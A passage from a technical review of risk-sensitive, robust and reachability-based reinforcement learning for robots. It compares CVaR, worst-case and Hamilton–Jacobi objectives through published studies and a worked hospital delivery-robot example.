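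This procedure does not exactly maximise the CVaR or Wang score of a whole run. PPO's advantage estimate counts the rewards of the next few steps without adjusting them for risk, and applies the risk measure only to the states the robot reaches afterwards. With Groom and colleagues' settings, the switch happens after about 20 steps on average, or two-thirds of a second.

The number of quantiles also limits which accidents the critic can represent. Groom and colleagues use 200, so each covers 0.5% of outcomes, and in the standard design the lowest one estimates the return at the 0.25% point. On the hospital's fast route, the return at that point is 10. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore predict 10 for every quantile at the start of the trip, and no distortion function could make those predictions reflect the collision. Representing a 1-in-1,000 collision would take at least 500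 quantiles, and a 1-in-100,000 collision would take at least 50,000. The limit matters less for a robot that makes many decisions, because shortly before a collision the risk may be 1 in 10, which 200 quantiles can represent.

### A risk dial on ANYmal

Schneider and colleagues trained a single policy for ANYmal using Wang's measure, with β ranging from −1.5 to 1.5. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked slowly at the most cautious setting and descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, but it did not attempt to climb a 55 cm barrier or step into a deep pit. At the boldest setting, it always attempted both and often fell.

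They compared this dial with two versions of ordinary PPO that changed the reward instead. One multiplied the reward for following speed commands by a number between 0 and 2. The other applied Wang's measure to the list of reward terms at each step. Both produced some range of caution but earned lower returns than DPPO. When the multiplier was 0, the robot learned to stop walking.

This is weaker evidence against reward design than it seems. Neither version simply raised the penalty for a fall, the first change a designer worried about falls would try, and each method had only one training run. At a neutral setting, with ten policies trained per method, DPPO and PPO earned almost the same return, 27.6 and 27.9.

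In the simulated tests, more cautious settings generally earned higher average returns, but the robot followed its speed commands less closely. DPPO with CVaR performed worst of the distributional versions. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training was less stable because CVaR leaves out part of the distribution.

They then commanded the real ANYmal to walk up steps at 1.2 metres per second. A refusal means the robot did not try, and a failure means it tried but did not get up the steps.

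| Setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm step: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Bold | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

On the high step, which the robot never managed to climb, the cautious setting avoided six of seven failed attempts. On the low step, the bold setting succeeded more often and also failed slightly less often than the cautious one. With seven or eight trials per setting, the small differences may be due to chance, but the low-step results suggest that a tentative attempt can be as risky as a bold one.

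In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained another four-legged robot, the Aliengo, on the worst 50% of predicted returns. They added large penalties for states such as extreme tilt, each applied with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. In simulation, their policy landed successfully in 92.7% of drops from a 40 cm platform, compared with 14.4% for PPO. From 45 cm, the figures were 30.5% and 13.9%. They also showed the real robot recovering from pushes and missed steps, but did not report success rates for those tests.

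Shi and colleagues argue that such rare penalties barely affect the average but strongly affect the worst outcomes. However, averaging over only the worst 50% of returns can at most double the weight of any outcome, so the gain may come more from ordinary stumbles, which make up much of the lower half of the returns, than from the rare penalties. Their controller could also turn caution off by switching to a risk-neutral policy when the middle half of the critic's predictions lay close together. On a mixed course, switching earned higher returns than either policy alone.

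### Groom and colleagues' mobile robot

In March 2026, Groom and colleagues applied DPPO to a simulated Toyota robot with a wheeled base and an arm. A teacher policy learned from exact information about nearby obstacles. A student policy then learned to copy it using depth-camera images, while keeping the adjustable risk setting. The two tasks were to reach a target among obstacles, one of which moved, and to pick up a cube.

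The effect was clearest in 800 attempts at one difficult pick, with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach. Cautious settings had a higher average return than bold ones over the worst 20% of attempts, but a lower average over all attempts. With bold settings, the robot grasped sooner and so spent more time earning points at the goal, but some of its grasps were poor. Groom and colleagues chose 20% because it left enough attempts for a reliable estimate, whereas the worst 1% would have been only eight attempts.

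Training with CVaR failed on the picking task, while Wang's measure and risk-neutral DPPO worked. Ordinary PPO also failed, so CVaR may not be the only cause. On the navigation task, CVaR policies worked at moderate settings but did much worse when the tail was narrower than 5%. Groom and colleagues think that values computed from so small a part of the predicted distribution are noisy. Wang's measure also produced less consistent behaviour at the two extremes of its risk parameter.

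A hospital would care about accidents far rarer than the worst 5% of runs, and adjusting β would not help much there either. At β = 1, the most cautious setting in this study, the hospital robot would still take the fast route when C = 100.

These bad outcomes are also mostly task failures. In the navigation reward, reaching the target adds 150 points and a collision subtracts 5, before both are scaled by the length of a time step. A collision also ends the run, so the robot mainly loses the reward for arriving. All the tests were in simulation. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that their critic accounts only for uncertainty due to chance, not uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

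### Few samples in the tail

A simpler way to train with CVaR needs no distributional critic. It runs a batch, keeps only the worst fraction α of runs, and uses them to improve the policy. At α = 1%, this discards 99% of the data. The worst 1% of a batch of 4,096 fast trips contains 41 trips, about four of them collisions. A batch of slow trips usually has no collisions.

Distributional critics use every run but do not escape the problem. Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point out that a quantile estimate has a variance proportional to

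τ(1 − τ) / f²,

where f is the probability density at that quantile. In a long, thin tail f is close to zero, so the estimate is very noisy.

Their remedy, EVAC, uses a theorem about extremes. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ξ sets how heavy the tail is and σ its scale. EVAC learns ordinary quantiles for the best 96% of outcomes. For the worst 4%, it fits ξ and σ, which takes less data than estimating each extreme quantile separately.

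In a simulated half-cheetah that risked a penalty for running too fast, EVAC exceeded the speed threshold 2.9% of the time, compared with 17% to 41% for three other risk-averse methods. Its reward was close to the best of theirs. In a two-legged walker that risked a penalty for leaning, EVAC crossed the threshold 3.0% of the time, compared with at least 15% for the other methods, but its reward was 173, compared with 588 for the highest-scoring method. Each time a robot crossed a threshold, it had a 5% chance of being penalized, which is far more likely than a collision in a hospital.

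Extreme value theory works best when severe accidents are larger versions of mild ones. If the reward depended on force, frequent light contacts might help predict a rare hard impact. But the hospital robot's return on the fast route is either 10 or −90, and nothing about the successful trips indicates how often −90 will occur.

### Learning too little from success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identified another weakness, which they call "blindness to success". In their example, a robot earns 16 points for reaching the target in a maze and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A short path passes through a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and does better over the worst 5% of runs.

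Standard CVaR training never learned the long path. At times, half of the runs in a batch took it, but none of those runs was in the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them. The runs it kept had usually reached neither the target nor the guard, and all returned exactly −32. Since none of the kept runs was better than another, the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of runs tie for the lowest return and each batch has 400 runs, the chance of escaping this situation within a million updates is less than 1 in 10 million.

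The method starts training on all runs and gradually narrows to the chosen fraction of worst runs, so the policy can first learn from successes. Meanwhile, the simulator produces dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur, and the algorithm gives those runs less weight to compensate. In the maze, the robot learned to take the long path when training combined both changes. With gradual narrowing alone it took the short path, and with extra danger alone it got stuck.

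In a simulated driving task, a car had to follow an erratic leader that occasionally braked hard. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1% of runs, which it was meant to improve. The combined method reduced losses on those runs by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that ordinary training allowed. However, the designer has to know which conditions might be dangerous and be able to control them in training.

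Other remedies keep the successful runs. *Return Capping* (2025), for example, limits their returns. This can work because, for a fixed threshold z, maximising the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is the same as maximising the average of returns capped at z. A run on the long path then counts as reaching the cap, which is better than −32. The method outperformed standard CVaR training in several environments, though results in some were sensitive to the choice of cap.

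*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second objective based on quantiles, so that every run contributes. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable cautious part, on the assumption that a robot needs to be cautious only in some places. That would suit a hospital robot that can drive normally along an empty corridor and needs to be careful only near doorways.

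### Plans that change midway

A robot that scores whole runs by CVaR can make a plan and later reject it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a corridor is clear on 99% of trips, and each of those trips returns 10 points. On the other 1% it is crowded, and the robot can either take a detour, which always returns 2 points, or push through. Pushing through returns 8 points if the robot avoids a collision and −92 if it doesn't, and it collides 1 time in 100.

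Before setting off, the robot scores its options on the worst 1% of trips, which are exactly the crowded ones. Pushing through averages 7 points on those trips and the detour gives 2, so it plans to push through. Once it meets the crowd, the worst 1% of what can still happen is the collision. Pushing through now scores −92, so the robot takes the detour. It may have chosen this corridor because of a plan it was never going to carry out. A robot that maximised the average would compare 7 with 2 both times, so it would push through as planned.

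Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a risk measure one step at a time. The robot assesses the risk of the last step, adds the result to the cost of the step before, assesses the risk of that total, and works back to the start. This makes the assessments consistent over time, but Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the final number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of a whole run. The method can also be very cautious. With a 50% tail at each step, ten steps can multiply the weight of the worst sequence of events by up to 1,024.

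*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) trains policies with this kind of step-by-step measure. Its theory also lets the degree of caution depend on the robot's state.

Another option is an exponential measure, which averages e raised to the total cost. This turns a sum over steps into a product, so the robot can assess the measure consistently step by step. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use one to make the probability of having stayed safe decline more slowly over the long run. An emergency controller does this even when a second controller, which handles the task, makes the least helpful choices. They tested the method on a grid world and a simulated car.

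### Limiting the tail of the cost

Designers can also apply CVaR to the cost signal and still average the reward. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) train a critic to predict the distribution of a run's total cost. They require the CVaR of that cost to stay within a limit, and they adjust a safety weight based on the CVaR instead of the average cost. Zeng and Dixit also favour a CVaR constraint, partly because successful runs continue to influence training through the average return.

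The two humanoids each average 0.5 unsafe steps per run. Robot A falls in 1 run in 100 and spends 50 steps on the floor, while Robot B dips too low for one step in half of its runs. Over the worst 10% of runs, Robot A averages 5 unsafe steps and Robot B averages 1. A CVaR limit therefore favours Robot B, unlike a chance constraint.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, apply this kind of test to five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They call a policy tail-safe only if the average over its worst 10% of runs is within the safety budget. With a budget of 0.5 unsafe steps, both humanoids would pass the usual test, which averages over all runs, but fail this one.

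A CVaR limit still depends on estimates of rare costs. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by fitting the tail of the cost distribution with extreme value theory and reusing the most extreme recorded samples more often in training. It reports far fewer violations during training, with competitive returns.

When every accident has the same cost, however, the CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on the average. If a hospital collision costs 1, a limit of 0.01 on the worst 1% of trips allows one collision in 10,000 trips, as the earlier limit on the average did, so the robot could still take the fast route on 1 trip in 11.

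## Planning for the worst conditions and the worst moment

Expected return and CVaR both depend on the designer's estimate of how often things go wrong. Worst-case objectives depend on it less, but roboticists use "worst-case" for two ideas. One is to plan for the worst conditions the robot might meet, such as a wet floor. The other is to judge each run by its worst moment, such as when the robot passes closest to a patient.

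### The worst conditions

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of probabilities for what happens after each action. A robust Markov decision process has a whole collection of such models, P, and scores a policy by its expected return under the model that is worst for it:

max over π of { min over p in P of J(π, p) }.

Suppose the hospital robot loses C = 300 points for a collision, and the floor may be wet. A wet floor would make a collision ten times as likely on either route.

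| Route | Expected return, dry | Expected return, wet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow | 7.997 | 7.97 | 7.97 |

The robust choice is the slow route. If the floor turns out to be dry every day, the hospital gives up 1.7 points per trip for protection it didn't need. Domain randomisation averages over conditions, so it would choose the fast route unless the floor was wet on more than about 64% of trips. The robust objective ignores how often the floor is wet, which is an advantage only when nobody knows how often that is. A robot that could detect the water would do better than one that followed either objective without detecting it, because it could take the fast route when the floor was dry and the slow one when it was wet.

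For tasks with many steps, the standard theory, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published in 2005, usually assumes that the worst model can differ freely from one state and action to the next. This assumption, called rectangularity, lets a computer solve the problem one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p of E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. It can also make the robot too pessimistic. If cleaners mop one stretch of corridor at a time, a rectangular model still allows every stretch to be wet when the robot arrives.

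### Worst conditions and worst outcomes

A designer might go further and ignore probabilities, scoring each route only by its worst possible outcome. That outcome is a collision on both routes, so the fast route scores 10 − 300 = −290 and the slow route 8 − 300 = −292, and the robot takes the fast route. Raising C doesn't help, because it lowers both scores equally. The CVaR of the worst one in a million trips favoured the fast route for the same reason.

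If the robot scored 0 for staying parked, it would never leave under this objective. A useful robust objective therefore keeps the probabilities but allows for variation in them within limits.

### Training against an adversary

Engineers rarely solve a robust Markov decision process exactly for a robot. They often approximate it with adversarial training, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues applied to simulated robots in 2017. A second network, the adversary, learns to make the robot fail:

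1. The robot acts while the adversary disturbs it, for example by pushing it or replacing some of its actions.
2. The robot's policy improves against the current adversary.
3. The adversary improves against the current policy, earning points when the robot does badly.
4. The cycle repeats.

A limit on the adversary's strength replaces the set P. Because the adversary is a learned policy, it may not find the worst disturbance that the limit allows.

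In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) compared this approach with several others on five simulated tasks, including walking and running. Each policy had a safety budget of 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. After training, they changed the simulated physics and checked how often policies stayed within the budget. The table shows reward and cost relative to standard constrained training.

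| Training | Within the budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter from the tests | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Risk-averse over models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The adversary chose the robot's action 5% of the time. On the four-legged running task, the adversarially trained policies earned about 7% less reward than the standard ones, but all of them met the budget, compared with 34% of the standard policies. On the cart-pole and two-legged tasks, the risk-averse method was safer. Domain randomisation earned the most reward, but it had the advantage of training on some of the test conditions.

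All of this took place in simulation. On hardware, an adversary would have to push a real robot towards accidents, so Queeney and Benosman looked for a method that doesn't need one. Their method takes each recorded movement and creates five altered copies, in which each measured quantity changes by up to 20% more or less than it really did. It then ranks the copies by predicted return and gives the worst one about 46% of the weight. It does the same for costs.

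### How CVaR relates to robustness

Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to planning for the worst an imaginary opponent could do by making bad models more likely, within limits set by the risk measure. Yinlam Chow and colleagues had proved a related result in 2015 for CVaR over a whole run. Their opponent can multiply the probability of each step by a factor, as long as the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/α. The worst expected return the opponent can cause equals the CVaR at level α.

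In the hospital robot example, the opponent at α = 10% can make a collision ten times as likely, just as the wet floor does. With C = 300, the CVaR of the worst 10% of dry trips is 7 for the fast route and 7.97 for the slow one, the same as the expected returns on a wet floor. A designer who believes the estimated collision rates are wrong by at most a factor of ten can therefore train with CVaR at 10% and skip the wet-floor simulations.

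The opponent's budget covers the whole run. Over ten steps, the opponent could use the full factor of ten once, or a factor of about 1.26 at every step. A rectangular model that allowed a factor of ten at each step could make a sequence of ten bad events ten billion times as likely, so the two approaches can lead to very different levels of caution.

The result justifies using CVaR when the designer's probabilities are wrong by a limited factor, but no value of α prepares the robot for events that the simulator leaves out. Those events have zero probability in the simulator, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

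### The worst moment of a run

Robust objectives usually still add up rewards over a run, so many good moments can make up for a bad one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, scores a run by its closest approach to failure. The designer defines a safety margin, ℓ(s), that is positive in safe states and negative in failures. For a delivery robot, this margin could be the distance to the nearest person minus 20 cm. Here are two runs of three steps, with margins in metres.

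| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.1 | 3 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Run A, in which the robot comes within 10 cm of someone, scores higher on the sum, while run B scores higher on the minimum. Adding a large enough penalty for negative margins to the sum would also put run B ahead, but the designer would have to choose the size of that penalty. Using the minimum avoids that choice.

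Let V(s) be the highest minimum margin that any policy can achieve from state s. A robot speeding towards a bed may still be two metres away, so its margin is positive, but if it can no longer stop in time, V is negative. To calculate V, note that the lowest margin from now on is either the current one or the lowest one still to come. The robot controls only the latter, so

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

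Engineers traditionally solved this equation on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) puts the practical limit of that method at about five continuous variables, far too few for a humanoid. A neural network can handle more, but the equation has too many solutions to serve as a training target. For a parked robot with a margin of 1, it reduces to V = min{1, V}, which holds for the correct value, 1, but also for any lower value, such as 0.3 or −5.

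Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor, building on Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Imagine that the run continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. If it stops, its lowest margin is the current one. Averaging the two cases gives the discounted safety Bellman equation:

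V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

An error in V(s′) now changes V(s) by at most γ times as much, so repeated updates shrink errors and converge to a single solution, which is 1 for the parked robot. Fisac and colleagues used the equation to learn safe policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

The discount can hide a failure, however. Take run A with γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot stays where it is after step 3. Working backwards, V is 3 at step 3 and −0.1 at step 2. At step 1 it is

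0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.21.

The value is positive, so the robot appears safe one step before it fails. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.069, which is correctly negative. This is why engineers often raise γ towards 1 during training. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this discount as ad hoc because it does not come from an objective for the whole run. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the boundary between safe and doomed states in the right place.

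A safety margin alone also gives the robot no reason to move. Hsu and colleagues combine it with a target margin, g(s), which is positive only at the goal:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

V is positive only if the robot can reach the goal without failing on the way. Discounting is conservative here because a run that stops before the robot arrives counts as a failure. In the safety-only equation, a run that stops just before a crash counts as safe.

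One equation can cover both the worst conditions and the worst moment. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust form of reachability in which the robot picks the best action, the most harmful disturbance follows, and the score is still the lowest margin at any moment.

Without such an opponent, scoring the worst moment does little to account for rare events. Suppose the hospital robot's closest approach to a person is 50 cm on a normal trip on either route, and a collision counts as −10 cm. Averaged over trips, the closest approach is 49.94 cm on the fast route and 49.9994 cm on the slow one. If a narrow corridor on the slow route reduced its normal closest approach to 49 cm, the fast route would score higher.

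### A simulated worker who looks for collisions

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) compared a sum with a maximum in tests of a factory delivery robot. The learner was a simulated worker, trained with PPO to find situations in which the robot would hit a person. The robot used a fixed controller, and in most tests it also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop.

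The worker earned between 0 and 1 point per time step for being near the moving robot, and 100 to 200 points for a collision, depending on speed. One version added up these points over the run, while the other gave the worker only the highest single score, at the end.

In the sum version, the worker often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended such runs, but it did not fully solve the problem. They found no such behaviour in the maximum version, which also reduced computing time by 19% to 61%. The maximum version found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the sum version did so in 19.

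This study simulated one robot and examined the tester's reward, not the robot's. But run A shows that a robot with a summed safety score has a similar loophole. The worker is also a kind of adversary. In some runs it exploited a gap between the scanner's detection zones, which a designer might not have thought to list as a bad condition.

### Reachability on real robots

Many failures are harder to turn into a margin than a distance is. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses one such failure, in which a robot arm spills sweets while lifting an open bag. The researchers trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learned from labelled images which latent states show a spill,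 and its output served as the margin. The robot then learned V and a safety policy inside the world model, so it did not have to spill more sweets during this training.

The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings, including 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling. In the tests, the safety policy took over from an ordinary policy whenever V fell too low. With a badly trained ordinary policy, this reduced runs with a spill from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and most of the remaining spills were small. With a well-trained policy, only one sweet fell out in 15 runs, both with and without the safety policy, so the safety policy did not noticeably interfere with good behaviour.

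A simulated task allowed a closer comparison. The robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over.

| Method | Success | Block knocked over | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Accumulated-risk critic, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Accumulated-risk critic, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

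The critic in the second and third rows used the same world model but estimated the discounted risk of a future failure, and its results depended heavily on the threshold. The reachability method still failed in 20% of runs, and with 50 runs per method, the gap between 28% and 20% is only four runs. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more reward tuning might have improved the result in the first row.

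These failures raise the question of how accurate the learned values are. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by pushing a real Unitree G1 humanoid and throwing balls at it. They used values learned in simulation to predict whether the robot would fall or be hit under its existing policy, and did not train a new one.

In the 2019 method, each update passes information about a fall to only the preceding step. Chen and colleagues instead take the worst reading over a random number of steps, up to 200, before relying on the critic's prediction. On the real robot, the 2019 method rated as safe 45% of the states that led to a failure in the pushing test and 72% in the ball test. The new method still rated 20% and 31% of them as safe. In simulation on flat ground, it missed only 0.2% of such states, so most of its errors in the pushing test appeared with the move to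 hardware.

### Choosing the set of conditions

The main objection to robust planning is that someone has to choose the set of conditions by hand. If the set is too wide, the robot becomes too cautious, and if it is too narrow, the worst-case score gives false assurance. With C = 300, the hospital robot switches to the slow route only if the set includes collision rates at least 6.7 times the estimate. If the designer allowed for a factor of five, the robot would take the fast route and collide about twice a day on a wet floor. With a factor of 3,000, both routes would score below zero in the worst case, so the robot would stay parked.

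In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, domain randomisation barely improved safety when it varied the wrong parameter. An advantage of robust planning is that engineers can measure friction or delay and set a range from the data, which is harder to do for a penalty weight. But they can do this only for conditions they have thought of.

One response is to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several networks to predict the next latent state and counts strong disagreement between them as a failure. It sets the disagreement threshold from recordings of familiar behaviour. In a simulated driving task with no failures in the training data, the method recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A looser threshold reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to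 43%, and a stricter one reduced the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

The kind of uncertainty the method measures also matters. In a simulated block-pulling task, the basic reachability method failed in 30% of runs and left 1% unfinished. When the robot avoided states where the networks disagreed, it failed in 20% and left 8% unfinished. When it avoided all unpredictability, including ordinary chance, it failed in 18% but left 28% unfinished.

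Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model expected. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. It takes the lowest safety value in a region around the next predicted state, and the region's radius grows or shrinks with the size of recent errors.

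Cao and Bansal tested four methods in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to drop a tomato into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. When the camera images arrived late, their method rescued twice as many of the failed attempts as the best alternative. In a separate simulation with an inaccurate world model, the disagreement-based method had the fewest failures but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's had the highest success rate.

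The designer still has to choose the maximum radius, which Cao and Bansal set from recordings of earlier runs. They acknowledge the same trade-off between excessive caution and false assurance. No radius helps if the latent state leaves out the hazard. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, and the robot must then treat them alike. If the hospital robot's encoder gave wet and dry floors the same latent state, the robot would have to avoid both or accept both.

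Cao and Bansal also say their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. A robot using it becomes more cautious only after its predictions start to fail, so on a wet floor it might have to slip first.

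## When the reward itself may be wrong

Limits, tail measures and worst-case objectives protect against bad luck and bad conditions, but they all depend on the numbers the designer wrote down. A reward can be wrong because it leaves something out, such as the bus passengers in Tallinn, or because it gives something the wrong weight. If a hospital collision is as bad as losing 1,000 fast deliveries, C should be 10,000, and a designer who writes C = 100 has set it a hundred times too low.

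### A rule that suited ordinary crashes

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles described the same sequence when it suspended the company's driverless permits.

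Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three: the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

None of these accounts attributes the manoeuvre to a learned reward, but a reward can fail in the same way. Pulling over is sensible after most minor side impacts, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A designer who considered only those crashes might reward a car for clearing the lane, and the car would behave well in them. But the same reward would favour driving off with someone underneath. In the Cruise case, doubt about the rule would not have been enough to prevent the manoeuvre, because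 the car's software had also misidentified what happened.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass, but never thinks about lava. On terrain without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it produce the same behaviour, so the written reward is no evidence about how bad lava is.

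To put this in symbols, write w̃ for the written reward, w* for the true one and M for the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(βU),

where U is the expected return, scored by the true reward, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that works well in those situations. The number β sets how reliably the designer does so. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

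P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) P(w*),

where P(w*) is its probability before anyone saw the written reward.

Suppose the hospital's designer wrote C = 100, and the prior probabilities are 90% that the true penalty is 100 and 10% that it is 10,000. If the designer tested the robot only at night, when the fast corridor was empty, the robot would have taken the fast route under either penalty. The written number is then no evidence for one penalty over the other, so the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%.

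Daytime tests, with the usual collision rates, would be more informative. If the true penalty were 10,000, the fast route would be worth 0 points per trip and the slow route 7.9, so a designer who wrote 100 would have made a serious mistake. If β = 1 and the designer could have written only 100 or 10,000, the probability that the true penalty is 10,000 falls to about 1 in 20,000.

That conclusion is too strong for rare failures. The formula assumes the designer can judge the average result of the robot's behaviour, but 100 daytime trips on the fast route have a 90% chance of no collision. A designer who watched them would probably see nothing wrong with C = 100.

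### Acting on several plausible rewards

The robot now has a range of rewards and has to choose a route. The table shows the expected return under each reward and two ways of combining them.

| Reward | Fast route | Slow route | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 100 (90% likely) | 9.9 | 7.999 | Fast |
| C = 10,000 (10% likely) | 0 | 7.9 | Slow |
| Average over both rewards | 8.91 | 7.99 | Fast |
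| Worst plausible reward | 0 | 7.9 | Slow |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty about the reward, because it gives the same result as a single reward with average weights. Here that reward has C = 1,090, below the break-even value of 2,020. The robot would switch to the slow route only if the higher penalty were at least 19% likely.

The robot therefore scores each plan by the lowest reward it would earn under any plausible reward function. This was tested on a simulated grid where lava, absent from the situations the designer had considered, covered 5% of the cells. The cautious robot entered the lava far less often than one that optimised its reward function as written. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, it went to a target that both recognised.

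The task became harder when the robot first classified each cell as a familiar terrain type. It sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the cautious method also did worse.

Worst-case scoring can also go wrong because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the reward with C = 10,000 also gave 20 points for every trip. The slow route would still score higher under that reward, by 27.9 points to 20. But C = 100 would now give the lower score for both routes, so the robot would take the fast one. To compare rewards, the designer must first choose a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including the starting state, which encourages a robot in serious doubt to stay where it is. The behaviour expected in the designer's original situations worked best, though the researchers expect the right choice to vary.

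The most serious objection is that a robot built this way avoids everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, a hospital robot might refuse to cross a new carpet. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer questions based on its uncertainty about the reward.

### Between the average and the worst reward

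Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer another reply to the objection. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average over rewards) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR over rewards).

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the Lagrange multiplier. The earlier CVaR averaged over the worst runs, whereas BROIL computes a policy's expected return under each plausible reward and then averages the worst of those results. It therefore guards against uncertainty about the reward, but accounts for random variation between runs only through the expected return.

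For the hospital robot, the worst 10% of rewards is the case where C = 10,000. The fast route scores 8.91λ and the slow route about 7.9 + 0.09λ, so the robot takes the fast route only if λ is above about 0.90.

Brown and colleagues argue that a robot's caution should depend on what is at stake. A car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner needs little caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern. They add that ignoring average performance can make even a car behave absurdly, for example by never merging onto a busy motorway.

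In one of several small simulated tests of BROIL, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines without knowing how much damage neglect would cause. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. As λ fell, it replaced parts more often, which slightly lowered expected return but greatly improved the result under the worst 1% of rewards. With λ = 0, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines.

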